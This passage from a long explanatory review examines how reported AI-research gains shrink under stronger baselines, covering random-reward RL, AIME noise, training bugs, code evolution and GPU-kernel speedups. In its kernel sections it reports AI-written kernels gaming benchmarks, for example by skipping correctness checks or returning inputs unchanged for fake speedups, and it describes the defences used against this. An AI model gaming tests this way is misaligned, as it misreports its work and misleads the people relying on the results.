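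This experiment is strong evidence against mathematical strength as the explanation, but it does not completely isolate the effect of memory. Besides being new, the problems differ from MATH-500 because they are long decimal calculations with a different kind of reward, and the model is less confident in each token when it solves them. By Wu's own account of clipping, random rewards should do little in that situation, whether or not anything has leaked. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several such surprising claims and found that many held only where the model was already strong at the task, while ordinary reinforcement learning also worked on harder tasks.

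Shao's group found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it could not have done from memorized answers alone. But the group also found that random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school competition. The gains from random and other flawed rewards largely vanished on the 2025 AIME, which was written after the model's release. Wu's test found signs of leakage for the 2024 questions and almost none for the 2025 ones. Leaked questions and the model's existing habits probably both contributed to the gain on MATH-500, but nobody has measured the share of each.

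Shao and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They replied that the effect appears with several prompts, and they never claimed that random rewards teach mathematics. In the first version of their paper, they suggested that training brings out abilities the model already has. In the revised abstract of February 2026, they write that on Qwen, random rewards can produce large gains "that do not reflect genuine capability improvements". Their main advice in both versions is to test new training methods on more than one family of models.

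### Random error on a 30-question test

The AIME has another problem as a test, which is that each year's set has only 30 questions. One more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. If a model solves a fraction p of all such problems, the standard error of its score on n of them is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For p = 0.3 and n = 30, the standard error is 8.4 points. A model whose true rate is 30% will often score from 20% to 40%, and about one time in 20 its score will miss the true rate by more than 16 points. On a 500-question test, the standard error is only 2 points. When two models are tested on separate sets of 30 questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 12 points.

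Running the test many times removes only part of this error. In an invented example, a model always solves 6 of the 30 questions, never solves 18, and solves each of the other 6 half the time. Its average score is 30%, but chance on those last six questions makes the score vary by about 4.1 points from run to run. Averaging ten runs reduces this variation to 1.3 points. The choice of questions adds an error of 7.3 points, which repeated runs can't reduce, because a different set of 30 would contain a different number of easy ones. Ten runs therefore reduce the total error only from 8.4 to 7.4 points. Giving two models the same questions helps more, because an unusually easy set then raises both scores.

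Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number used to start the random choice of tokens. Scores varied by 5 to 15 points, with the most variation on small tests. Running the same model on different computing clusters changed its AIME score by up to 8 points. They recommend running small tests at least ten times, using the best temperature for each model.

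They then retested published models under these rules. Open-RS, a set of three small models, had reportedly gained 10 to 15 points from reinforcement learning. In the retest, the three scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on the 2024 AIME, against 28.7% for the model they started from. Some other gains appeared on only one year's test. LIMR's score rose from 20.7% to 30.7% on the 2024 AIME but fell from 8.7% to 7.8% on the 2025 one.

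### Software bugs in the standard pipeline

Developers usually train a reasoning model in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions, and reinforcement learning follows. In 2025 several groups proposed mixing the two kinds of training and reported better results than the two-stage method. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced much of this advantage to two software bugs that had weakened the supervised stage of the baseline.

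The worse bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. When a batch of examples is too large for a GPU's memory, the software splits it into smaller pieces, calculates a gradient for each piece and adds up the gradients before changing the weights. In one memory-saving mode, DeepSpeed used the gradient from the first piece and dropped the rest. If it split a batch of 64 examples into eight equal pieces, the model would learn from only eight examples. The bug had been there since September 2024 and produced no error message.

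The other bug was in how some training programs averaged the loss. They averaged it within each piece of a batch and then averaged the results, which gives short answers too much weight. If one piece has 100 tokens with an average loss of 2 and another has 900 tokens with an average loss of 1, the correct average is 1.1, but the faulty method gives 1.5.

Limozin and colleagues fixed the bugs one at a time on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

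| Supervised training | Average score on six tests |
|---|---|
| Both bugs | 48.3 |
| Averaging fixed | 49.1 |
| Gradients fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| Separate software without the bugs | 53.8 |

The mixed methods ran on software that does not use DeepSpeed, so the gradient bug affected only the baselines. Another group had weakened its baseline without a bug, by using a learning rate ten times lower than the others. With better settings, that baseline rose from 48.3 to 53.8, and the mixed method's lead over supervised training alone shrank from 7.6 points to 2.1.

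When supervised training was done properly, following it with reinforcement learning gave Qwen an average score of 57.0 on six math tests, compared with 53.2 for the best of five methods that mix the two kinds of training. On Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 43.7 and 21.5. Cutting reinforcement learning from 500 steps to 50 lowered the Qwen score to 55.6, but this shorter version used about half as much computation as one mixed method and two-fifths as much as another.

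Limozin and colleagues reran only two of the five mixed methods, once each, and took the other scores from the original papers. Two groups had not published enough detail to confirm that the bugs affected their baselines. On tests of science and general knowledge, one mixed method still scored 62.5, compared with 59.9 for the two-stage method. Mixed training might also help a model that has already had proper supervised training, which none of the groups tried. But the groups claimed that mixing could replace the two-stage method, and the corrected baseline refutes that claim on mathematics for these models.

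### Gains that remain with stronger baselines

The same experiments show that reinforcement learning itself works. After bug-free supervised training, it added another 4.8 points on Qwen and 9.8 on Llama. Both gains are many times larger than the variation between the three training runs.

Several gains also held up when Hochlehnert and colleagues retested them. DeepScaleR, trained by reinforcement learning from the same starting model as Open-RS, improved from 22.3% to 30.3% on the 2025 AIME. With ten runs each, that difference is almost four times the error from run-to-run variation. Open Reasoner Zero, trained from Qwen2.5-7B, rose from 0% to 15.7% on the same test. It also beat the version that Qwen's developers trained to follow instructions, which scored 7.3%. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that several headline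 gaps shrank or vanished with equal budgets and clean tests, but still calls the method valuable and ready for industry.

All these experiments used small models, and the audits did not directly test the large reinforcement learning runs behind systems such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Hochlehnert's results contain indirect evidence about R1. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions written by R1, with no reinforcement learning of the small model. The resulting model scored 39.0% on the 2025 AIME, while Qwen's own instruction-trained version scored 10.7%. Some of that difference comes from R1's much greater size and from a longer limit on answers, but a badly chosen prompt or a lucky seed could not explain a difference this large.

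## AI program search against random sampling

Code evolution uses a language model to search for better programs. The model proposes changes to a program, a scorer runs and ranks the new versions, and the best ones go into the model's prompt for the next round. Since 2025 these systems have set records in mathematics and written code that Google uses in its data centers. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, February 2026) compared them with much simpler methods, one of which just asks the model for many programs and keeps the best. At least one simple method did about as well as code evolution in every area tested.

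### AlphaEvolve's loop and its results

The best-known system is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in May 2025. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how it works:

1. The user supplies a scoring function and a starting program, which can be very crude.
2. AlphaEvolve draws a program from its database and puts it in a prompt, along with other earlier programs and their scores.
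3. A language model proposes edits.
4. AlphaEvolve runs the edited program, scores it and adds it to the database. The database favors high scores but keeps some variety, so that the search does not settle on one idea too early.

In mathematics, the evolved program is often a search procedure rather than the answer itself. It starts from the best construction found so far and has a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it.

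Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method needs. A scheduling rule it wrote recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity.

One claim based on these results is that the whole system, including the language model, the scorer, the problem statement and a large computing budget, found something new. Anyone can check a construction, so this claim doesn't depend on how the search worked. A separate claim is that the evolutionary search deserves the credit, and testing that requires a baseline without the evolution.

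Novikov and colleagues ran such a baseline, giving the model the same starting program every time. It did clearly worse on matrix multiplication and on kissing numbers (how many equal spheres can touch a central one). But this baseline never shows the model any of its earlier successes, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of choosing good programs to build on from the benefit of seeing any working program at all.

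### The two baselines

Gideoni and colleagues' first baseline, independent sampling, sends the model the same prompt repeatedly, runs every program and keeps the best. The second, sequential sampling, starts with 20 programs. For each new program, it adds to the prompt three programs chosen at random from those that ran without errors in the previous round, along with their scores. In the mathematical tests, it restarted after ten rounds. Neither baseline favors high-scoring programs when it builds the next prompt, so sequential sampling tests a question that Google's experiment left open.

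AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so the researchers mainly compared the baselines with ShinkaEvolve, an open system built at the company Sakana AI (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025). Gideoni did part of the work as an intern there, Risi works there, and Lange helped with the ShinkaEvolve runs, so the researchers are less likely to have run the system badly. They also tuned it slightly, because it was not competitive with the baselines on its default settings.

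The methods had equal budgets, with a different limit in each area. For mathematics, each method could use $20 of language-model calls per problem. All three methods used Google's Gemini 2.5 models and the same prompts, which contained little expert knowledge. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem because of the cost.

### Nine mathematical bounds

The researchers took nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. The arrows show whether a higher or lower number is better.

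| Problem | Record before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve, $20 | Independent sampling, $20 | Sequential sampling, $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality ↓ | 1.5098 | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality ↑ | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality ↓ | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap ↓ | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
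| Sums and differences of sets ↑ | 1.1447 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of distances, 16 points ↓ | 12.890 | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles ↑ | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions ↑ | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Packing 26 circles ↑ | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, tied on two and lost on three. Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two, tied on two and lost on five. ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem, so the results are too close to rank sequential sampling above it, but they show no sign that ShinkaEvolve's extra components helped. ShinkaEvolve has tens of settings, while sequential sampling has three and independent sampling has none.

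For $20, sequential sampling also beat the pre-AlphaEvolve record on four of the nine problems. The model could not have copied AlphaEvolve's answers, because its training data ended in January 2025.

All three low-budget methods clearly failed on the kissing number problem, where none came close to the old record of 592, let alone AlphaEvolve's 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so the table doesn't show which of its advantages mattered. The nine problems also don't include matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve's most famous result.

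Prompts can distort comparisons like these. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for packing circles includes expert hints, such as placing larger circles near the center. ShinkaEvolve found its best known packing in all three runs with the hints, but in only one of three without them. The hints made both baselines worse, perhaps because ShinkaEvolve's developers had written them to prevent that system's typical mistakes.

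### How much came from posing the problem

The uncertainty inequality shows how much a better formulation can add. It concerns a function f and its Fourier transform f̂, which describes the function as a mix of waves. A(f) is the smallest distance from zero beyond which f is never negative. For symmetric functions where neither f nor f̂ is positive at zero,

A(f) × A(f̂) ≥ C

Mathematicians want the largest C that works for every such function. Any function gives an upper bound on C, so a function with a smaller product improves the bound.

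A useful family of functions is

f(x) = [α₀H₀(y) + α₁H₄(y) + α₂H₈(y) + …] × e^(−πx²), with y = √(2π) × x

The H's are standard polynomials, and the searcher picks the α's so that f(0) = 0. Each of these functions equals its own Fourier transform, so the product is A(f)².

The two-term case is easy to work out by hand. H₀ is 1 and H₄ is 16y⁴ − 48y² + 12, so f(0) = 0 requires α₀ = −12α₁. The expression in the brackets is then a multiple of y²(y² − 3), which is never negative once y² reaches 3. That happens at x² = 3/(2π), so the bound is 0.477.

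In 2017 mathematicians used four terms and reached 0.3523. AlphaEvolve reached 0.3521 by finding better coefficients for four terms, and the three $20 methods did the same. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight terms, which makes better functions possible, and rescaled the polynomials to reduce rounding errors. With these changes, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482.

The total improvement is 0.0041. Better search within the old formulation contributed 0.0002, or about 5%, and the new formulation made the other 95% possible. Finding good coefficients in the larger family still required a search, but any of the three methods could do it.

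This is one favorable example. For three other problems, the researchers only made the search space smaller. When they limited the circles to a radius of 0.1, for instance, all three methods reached 2.514 and no higher. This shows that a tight formulation caps the result, but not that a looser one would always improve it.

In *ImprovEvolve*, Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2026) had a language model write three small functions instead of the usual complete program that outputs a solution. The functions create a starting arrangement, improve an arrangement and shake it up, and a fixed procedure alternates between shaking and improving. On the problem of packing 11 hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon, this method reached a side length of 3.9245, compared with 3.9296 for ordinary code evolution with the same evolutionary settings and time limit. AlphaEvolve had reached 3.9301.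 Conventional optimization software, with no language model, reached 3.9249 after other researchers rewrote the problem in a suitable form.

People also did much of this work for AlphaEvolve. Novikov and colleagues say the mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the open problems on which it made discoveries and advised on how to pose them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, describes experts who spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would guide it to valid solutions.

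### Lucky agent designs

The second area was the design of agents. An agent design, or scaffold, is a program that calls a language model several times to answer a question, for example to draft an answer and then check it. Testing was the main expense, at roughly $1 to $10 per design, so the researchers limited how many they tested. Independent sampling was allowed 50 designs, ShinkaEvolve tested about 60, and ADAS, an older system, could test up to 90.

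Each search tested its designs on the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME, three times each, and picked the one with the highest score. The researchers then tried the winners on the 2025 AIME. Accuracy fell by more than 10% for every search method, but by only about 5% for majority vote, a hand-made design that asks the model the same question five or ten times and returns the most common answer. Majority vote beat all the automatically found designs on the 2025 questions.

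Choosing the highest of many noisy scores favors designs that got lucky. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard error to 0.5 points would take more than 60 repetitions of each question. With three repetitions, the standard error is therefore at least 2.2 points. Suppose 50 designs all have a true accuracy of 40%. The best of them will score about 45% on average by chance, and the extra 5 points will disappear in the next test. A search can also pick a design that happens to suit those 30 questions.

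Majority vote avoids this problem because nobody chose it for a lucky score. It also makes good use of repeated calls. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and its wrong answers are scattered over many numbers, the right one will usually be the most common of ten answers.

When the researchers retested the designs ten times, they found no clear difference between ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling. The probability that a run of ShinkaEvolve's design would beat a run of the design from independent sampling was 0.49. They then changed how independent sampling picked its winner by retesting the top designs more often and comparing whole sets of scores instead of averages. Retesting only the top 20% takes about half the resources of testing every design thoroughly. The new winner beat all the earlier automatic designs but was only about as good as a majority vote of ten.

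### Machine-learning and programming contests

The third area used ten past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. Each method had 24 hours and one GPU per competition. The code-evolution system was AIDE, which was designed for this kind of contest.

Sequential sampling beat AIDE in six of the ten tasks, and independent sampling beat it in only two. Sequential sampling and AIDE each scored high enough for a medal in five tasks, including gold in two. Six wins out of ten is no evidence that sequential sampling is better, especially as some margins were tiny, such as 0.9623 against 0.9620, but independent sampling was clearly weaker here. Both baselines also needed an extra step in which the model repaired its code until it ran, because its first attempts almost never ran.

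A later version of the paper adds ten programming contests on hard optimization problems, such as scheduling. Each method wrote 50 programs per problem, and both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten. These scores come from public test cases, and such scores can be misleading. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) rescored programs from four evolution systems on hidden cases from the same contests. Two of the systems had overfitted to the public cases on at least 30% of the problems.

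Pelleriti and colleagues also show that these searches waste a lot of effort. In 121 runs of 100 rounds each, the winning program was typically only four to six edits away from the starting one. The most common edit was adjusting numerical settings, and about 30% of the lines added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier.

### Do harder problems need evolution?

One objection is that simple sampling will stall on harder problems, where a solution takes many steps that build on each other. The kissing number and Kaggle results support this for independent sampling. Pelleriti and colleagues note that evolution sometimes clearly beats independent sampling, although the gains depend heavily on the task and setup. The design of the evolution system can also matter. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that a new system beat both ShinkaEvolve and another open rival on six of nine problems with matched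 budgets, but this result compares evolution systems with each other, not with simple sampling.

Google DeepMind ran the most direct test on hard problems, using its own agent. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent, which writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It combines an evolving population of partial proofs with AlphaProof, a specialized theorem prover, and it solved 9 of 353 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős. The researchers then gave those nine problems to a basic agent that had neither the evolving population nor AlphaProof. The basic agent made several independent attempts at each problem, and in each attempt it revised its proof in response to Lean's error messages.

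The basic agent solved all nine, although it cost more on the hardest ones. The evolutionary search and the theorem prover saved money on those problems but weren't necessary. The test favors the elaborate agent because it includes only problems that agent had already solved, and the basic one might have solved others. But the basic agent learns from its errors within each attempt, unlike random sampling, so the result provides little evidence on whether independent sampling could do the same. Tsoukalas and colleagues see a shift "toward simple agentic loops as LLMs become more capable".

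Google also tried its elaborate agent on 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, and it proved 44. In August, Adamczewski (2026, *OEIS Open*) gave the same conjectures to ordinary language models with a few basic tools and a limit of $50 per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 at an average of $10 per success, about what Google estimated for its own agent.

That threefold gap can't be credited to the simpler design, because Opus 4.8 came out about three months after the main model in Google's agent. Google's team also checked by hand that its 44 conjectures were translated correctly into Lean, and Adamczewski did not. A fairer test in the same paper kept the models fixed and changed only the agent. Adding helper agents, a memory and a to-do list did not raise the number solved on 100 of the conjectures, with a limit of $200 each.

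## AI-written GPU code and its reported speedups

Developers also use AI to write GPU kernels, programs that each carry out one operation on a graphics processor, such as multiplying two matrices. A language model runs a huge number of these operations, so faster kernels make it cheaper to run. In 2025 two groups reported speedups of ten times or more from AI-written kernels, then lowered their average speedups to about 1.5 and 3 times. By November 2026, AI agents were writing kernels that ran about four times as fast as an optimized baseline.

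### PyTorch's two modes and the fast_p score

Most AI researchers write their models in PyTorch, a library that comes with ready-made kernels. In its ordinary "eager" mode, PyTorch runs a separate kernel for each operation as soon as the program reaches it. Its compiled mode, torch.compile, first analyzes the program and merges operations into one kernel where it can. This merging, called fusion, saves time by reducing transfers to and from the GPU's memory, which often take longer than the arithmetic.

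Suppose a program adds a constant to each of 100 million numbers and then replaces the negative results with zero. At 4 bytes per number, the list takes 0.4 gigabytes. Eager mode reads and writes the list twice, which moves 1.6 gigabytes. A fused kernel reads and writes it once, which moves 0.8 gigabytes.

The standard test of AI-written kernels comes from *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025). It has 250 tasks, of which 100 are single operations, 100 are short sequences that fusion can speed up, and 50 are complete neural networks. A language model gets PyTorch code and writes a faster replacement. The benchmark compares the outputs on five random inputs, times both versions, and calculates

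fast_p = (number of tasks with a correct kernel and a speedup above p) / (number of tasks)

Suppose six of ten kernels are correct, with speedups of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2, 1.5, 2.5 and 40. Then fast_0 is 60%, fast_1 is 40% and fast_2 is 20%. The 40-fold speedup raises these scores no more than the 2.5-fold one does.

The score still depends on the baseline. In early 2025, DeepSeek-R1 beat eager mode on 12% of the single operations and compiled mode on 38%. Compiled mode was the weaker baseline here because it adds a small delay to every run, which matters when the operation is very quick.

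### Sakana's faulty test

In February 2025 Sakana AI, the company behind ShinkaEvolve, announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses evolutionary search to write kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs. According to Hackster's *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company claimed its kernels ran common PyTorch operations 10 to 100 times faster. The technical report, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), gave a median speedup of only 1.34 times over PyTorch's eager mode across all 250 KernelBench tasks, so the headline range described extreme results even before any correction.

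Some of the largest reported speedups were false. When outsiders retested a kernel that Sakana had listed as 150 times faster than PyTorch, it ran three times slower. The test program had a flaw that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Sakana acknowledged this within days, apologized and promised a revised paper. Its chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that the real gain would be "closer to the 10% to 100% level", as quoted in Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*.

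The company's follow-up, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), reports an average speedup of 3.13 times on the first 200 KernelBench tasks. Excluding tasks with known loopholes reduced the average to 1.49 times. Some of the excluded kernels had fake speedups of 50 to 120 times.

Some tasks were badly designed, so better checking of outputs would not have closed every loophole. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* gives the example of averaging the output of softmax, a function that turns n numbers into n positive numbers that add up to 1, so their average is always 1/n. A kernel can return that value without reading its input and be right every time, so the only remedy is to change the task. The lab has repaired or replaced many such tasks.

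### CUDA-L1 and PyTorch features on one side only

The DeepReinforce team used reinforcement learning to train CUDA-L1, a language model, to write fast GPU kernels. Its reported speedups had problems with both the baseline and the measurements. The first abstract, still on the paper's Hugging Face page, claimed a mean speedup of 17.7 times and a peak of 449. The revised paper, *CUDA-L1* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), reports a mean of 3.12, a median of 1.42 and a peak of 120. The researchers explain that 82 of their 250 early kernels exploited a flaw in KernelBench's timing, which produced a false overall speedup of 18.

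On the Hugging Face page, a programmer who had retested some of the kernels raised further objections. Some kernels were fast because they used standard PyTorch features that the baseline could also have used. One such feature is CUDA graphs, which record a series of kernel launches and replay them together, so the main processor doesn't have to start each kernel separately. Other kernels changed PyTorch's settings, and some solutions contained no new GPU code at all. After removing these advantages and fixing the timing, the programmer found speedups below 1.5x on all five problems tested. Five problems is a small sample, but the objection is sound.

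The researchers responded by fixing the timing and adding three baselines. They had the language model Claude 4 rewrite KernelBench's code for the baseline that uses CUDA graphs.

| Baseline | Mean speedup | Median speedup | Peak | Tasks where CUDA-L1 was over 1% faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager PyTorch | 3.12 | 1.42 | 120 | 226 of 250 |
| Compiled | 2.77 | 1.72 | 69 | 203 of 250 |
| Compiled, reduced overhead | 2.88 | 1.67 | 80.1 | 200 of 250 |
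| CUDA graphs | 2.81 | 1.20 | 97.9 | 147 of 229 |

CUDA graphs are the strongest baseline, cutting CUDA-L1's median gain from 42% to 20%. CUDA-L1 was clearly faster on only 64% of the tasks in that comparison. CUDA graphs reduce launch delays, which mattered a lot because many of the original tasks were tiny. One took 0.013 milliseconds, and the Stanford lab later enlarged it to take about 7 milliseconds.

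No single baseline is the fastest on every task, so even this table can overstate the new kernels' speedups. Suppose one task takes 10 milliseconds in eager mode and 16 compiled, and another takes 16 in eager mode and 10 compiled. A kernel that takes 10 milliseconds on each has a mean speedup of 1.3 over either mode, but its speedup over the faster mode on each task is 1. The faster mode is the fairer baseline because a programmer can try both and keep the faster one.

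KernelBench's reference code is sometimes weak too. One task multiplies a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except along its diagonal, by an ordinary matrix. The reference code builds the full diagonal matrix, zeros included, and performs a full matrix multiplication. For an N × N diagonal matrix and an N × M ordinary one, that takes N²M multiplications, but scaling each row of the ordinary matrix by the matching diagonal entry takes only NM. CUDA-L1 found the row-scaling method, and its code ran 64 times faster than the reference. Sakana had reported a speedup of about 57 times for its system on the same kind of operation. The gain is real, but a PyTorch programmer can get most of it by writing the row scaling in one line.

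### How a few tasks raise the mean

CUDA-L1's mean speedup is more than twice its median because a few tasks had very large speedups. Removing the one task with a speedup of 120 lowers the mean from 3.12 across 250 tasks to about 2.65 across the other 249. When the researchers ran the same kernels on a newer GPU, the H100, the mean rose to 3.85 while the median fell to 1.32.

In an invented example, nine kernels have a speedup of 1.4 and a tenth has a speedup of 20. There are several ways to summarize them:

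- The mean is (9 × 1.4 + 20)/10 = 3.26.
- The median is 1.4.
- The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten speedups and takes the tenth root, is 1.83.
- If each task originally took one second, the total time falls from 10 seconds to 9/1.4 + 1/20, or about 6.5 seconds, which is an overall speedup of 1.54.

The last figure is the relevant one for someone who runs all ten tasks equally often. The mean is more than twice as large because the 20-fold speedup on one task raises it sharply, even though speeding up that task can save at most the one second it takes. The geometric mean is less sensitive to extremes, and most of the 2026 papers use it. *LLM4LLM* (2026) lists both means for several systems. For the AI CUDA Engineer on KernelBench's short sequences, the mean is 1.36 and the geometric mean is 1.21.

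### The least time the hardware allows

A different remedy is to compare a kernel with what the GPU can physically do. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, took this approach at NVIDIA with 235 tasks from 124 AI models. SOL stands for "speed of light", the engineers' name for the shortest possible running time:

T_SOL = max(arithmetic operations / operations per second, bytes moved / bytes per second)

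The formula takes the larger of the two times because a GPU can calculate and move data simultaneously, so the slower activity sets the limit. The Stanford lab works through the case of multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices on an H100, with 2 bytes per number:

1. Each of the 4096² results needs 4096 multiplications and about as many additions. That makes 2 × 4096³, or 137 billion operations. At 990 trillion per second, they take about 0.14 milliseconds.
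2. The GPU has to read two matrices and write one. That makes 3 × 4096² × 2 bytes, or about 100 megabytes. At 3.35 terabytes per second, this takes 0.03 milliseconds.
3. The bound is therefore 0.14 milliseconds, and arithmetic is the bottleneck.

Data movement is the bottleneck in the earlier example of adding a constant and removing negatives. The fused version has to move 0.8 gigabytes, which takes at least 0.24 milliseconds on the same GPU. Eager mode moves twice as much, which takes at least 0.48 milliseconds.

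NVIDIA's benchmark turns the bound into a score:

S = (T_b − T_SOL) / ((T_k − T_SOL) + (T_b − T_SOL))

T_k is the kernel's time and T_b is the baseline's. A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, one that reaches the bound scores 1, and one with wrong output scores 0. If the bound is 50 microseconds and T_b is 100, a kernel with a T_k of 60 scores 50/(10 + 50), or 0.83.

The baseline is a version of the task's defining PyTorch code that AI agents optimized over several rounds, using only PyTorch and standard Python packages. The developers wrote the original code to be clear rather than fast. NVIDIA keeps the optimized programs private.

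Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.10) between a kernel's speedup over the original PyTorch code and its distance from the bound. A kernel could be ten times faster than the PyTorch code and still take more than ten times the minimum time the hardware allows. The bound can also be used to spot impossible results. A kernel reported to multiply those two matrices in 0.05 milliseconds can't have done the full calculation.

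Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, used such bounds to help detect cheating and to decide when an agent should stop. Without their checks, the reported speedups would have been up to 1.9 times too high. Stopping when a task was close to the bound or no longer improving cut the text the models had to process by 19% to 43%, while keeping at least 95% of the speedup.

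### What the bound leaves unsolved

The hardware bound is fixed, but the score still depends on the baseline. In this invented comparison, times are in microseconds.

| Task | Bound | Baseline | Kernel | Speedup | Kernel time / bound | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 100 | 60 | 1.67 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| B | 5 | 100 | 20 | 5 | 4 | 0.86 |

Kernel B scores higher even though it is much further from its bound, because its baseline was very slow. NVIDIA may also replace the baselines with faster ones. If task A's baseline improved to 80 microseconds, the same kernel's score would fall to 0.75. Dividing kernel time by the bound avoids both problems because the result doesn't depend on the baseline.

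The bound can be wrong. NVIDIA's tool calculates it from the sizes of the arrays and ignores their contents, so it can miss legitimate shortcuts. For the diagonal matrix, a bound based on the full multiplication would be too high, and a kernel that uses the shortcut could beat it. NVIDIA therefore treats any result below the bound as a reason to inspect both the kernel and the bound. The bound can also be too low, since heat and power limits can keep a real GPU from reaching its theoretical speed.

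An incorrect kernel can also run in a plausible amount of time. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a GPT-5.5 kernel that recorded a 374-fold speedup by returning all-positive test inputs unchanged, the trick Chen found. A hardware bound would catch this kernel because it moves no data. But a kernel that copied the input to a new location would move as much data as a correct one, so its time would look normal. Zhang's group instead repeated the correctness tests with the inputs negated, tripled and divided by 100.

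Lin's group combined the bound with other defenses, including randomized inputs, checks for hidden work and an AI reviewer. Together, these flagged 14.5% of the agents' submissions as attempts to cheat. People can't easily do this checking themselves, since a typical kernel in one leading system is about 7,000 lines long.

### Results in 2026

KernelBench-Verified also strengthened the baseline by turning on TF32, a PyTorch setting that makes matrix multiplication up to eight times faster at slightly lower precision. Seven models each made five attempts at every task, without seeing any test results. GPT-5.5 did best, with a geometric mean speedup of 1.43 under the usual rules. With TF32 and the extra tests, this fell to 0.88, so its kernels were typically slower than PyTorch. On the short sequences, TF32 alone cut its speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the extra tests lowered it only slightly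 further, to 0.85.

This baseline may be slightly too strong. The models received ordinary PyTorch code without the setting, so a kernel that kept full precision was compared with a lower-precision baseline. GPT-5.5's kernels still beat PyTorch on about half the tasks. A developer could keep those kernels and use PyTorch for the rest.

Agents that test and revise their kernels do better. Hari's group gave such agents a simplified programming language and information about the hardware's performance limit. On 59 KernelBench tasks, the geometric mean speedup over PyTorch was 1.56 with GPT-5-mini and 2.07 with GPT-5. Without this help, GPT-5-mini's kernels ran at 0.40 times PyTorch's speed.

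Results also vary with the GPU. *KernelBenchX* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested kernels from several older systems on six GPU models. Between 18% and 76% of the correct kernels were slower than eager PyTorch, depending on the GPU.

Qu, Wang and colleagues at Amazon (2026) reported much stronger results in *CompoundingKernel*. They ran more than a thousand agent sessions at once, using Claude Opus 5.5, and on November 11 their kernels ranked first on three of SOL-ExecBench's four public leaderboards. On those boards' 209 tasks, the geometric mean speedup over NVIDIA's optimized baseline was 4.40 and the median was 3.78. Two kernels were slower than the baseline.

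One of the 209 speedups was 1,062x. It would add about 5 to an ordinary mean, but removing it lowers the geometric mean only from 4.40x to about 4.29x, so the gain is broad.

Qu and colleagues measured a speedup of 11.2 over torch.compile on their own machines. On the official site, the same kernels had a speedup of 4.47 over NVIDIA's baseline. They attribute the difference to their GPUs' higher clock speed, a factor of 1.19, and to torch.compile being slower than NVIDIA's baseline, a factor of 2.11. Multiplying 4.47 by both factors gives 11.2.

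These leaderboards also show the weakness of the SOL score. The "Quantization" board covers low-precision operations, while "L1" covers single operations.

| Board | Score | Speedup over baseline | Speedup of a perfect kernel | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.823 | 4.04 | About 10 | About 2.5 times |
| Quantization | 0.910 | 9.19 | About 38 | About 4 times |

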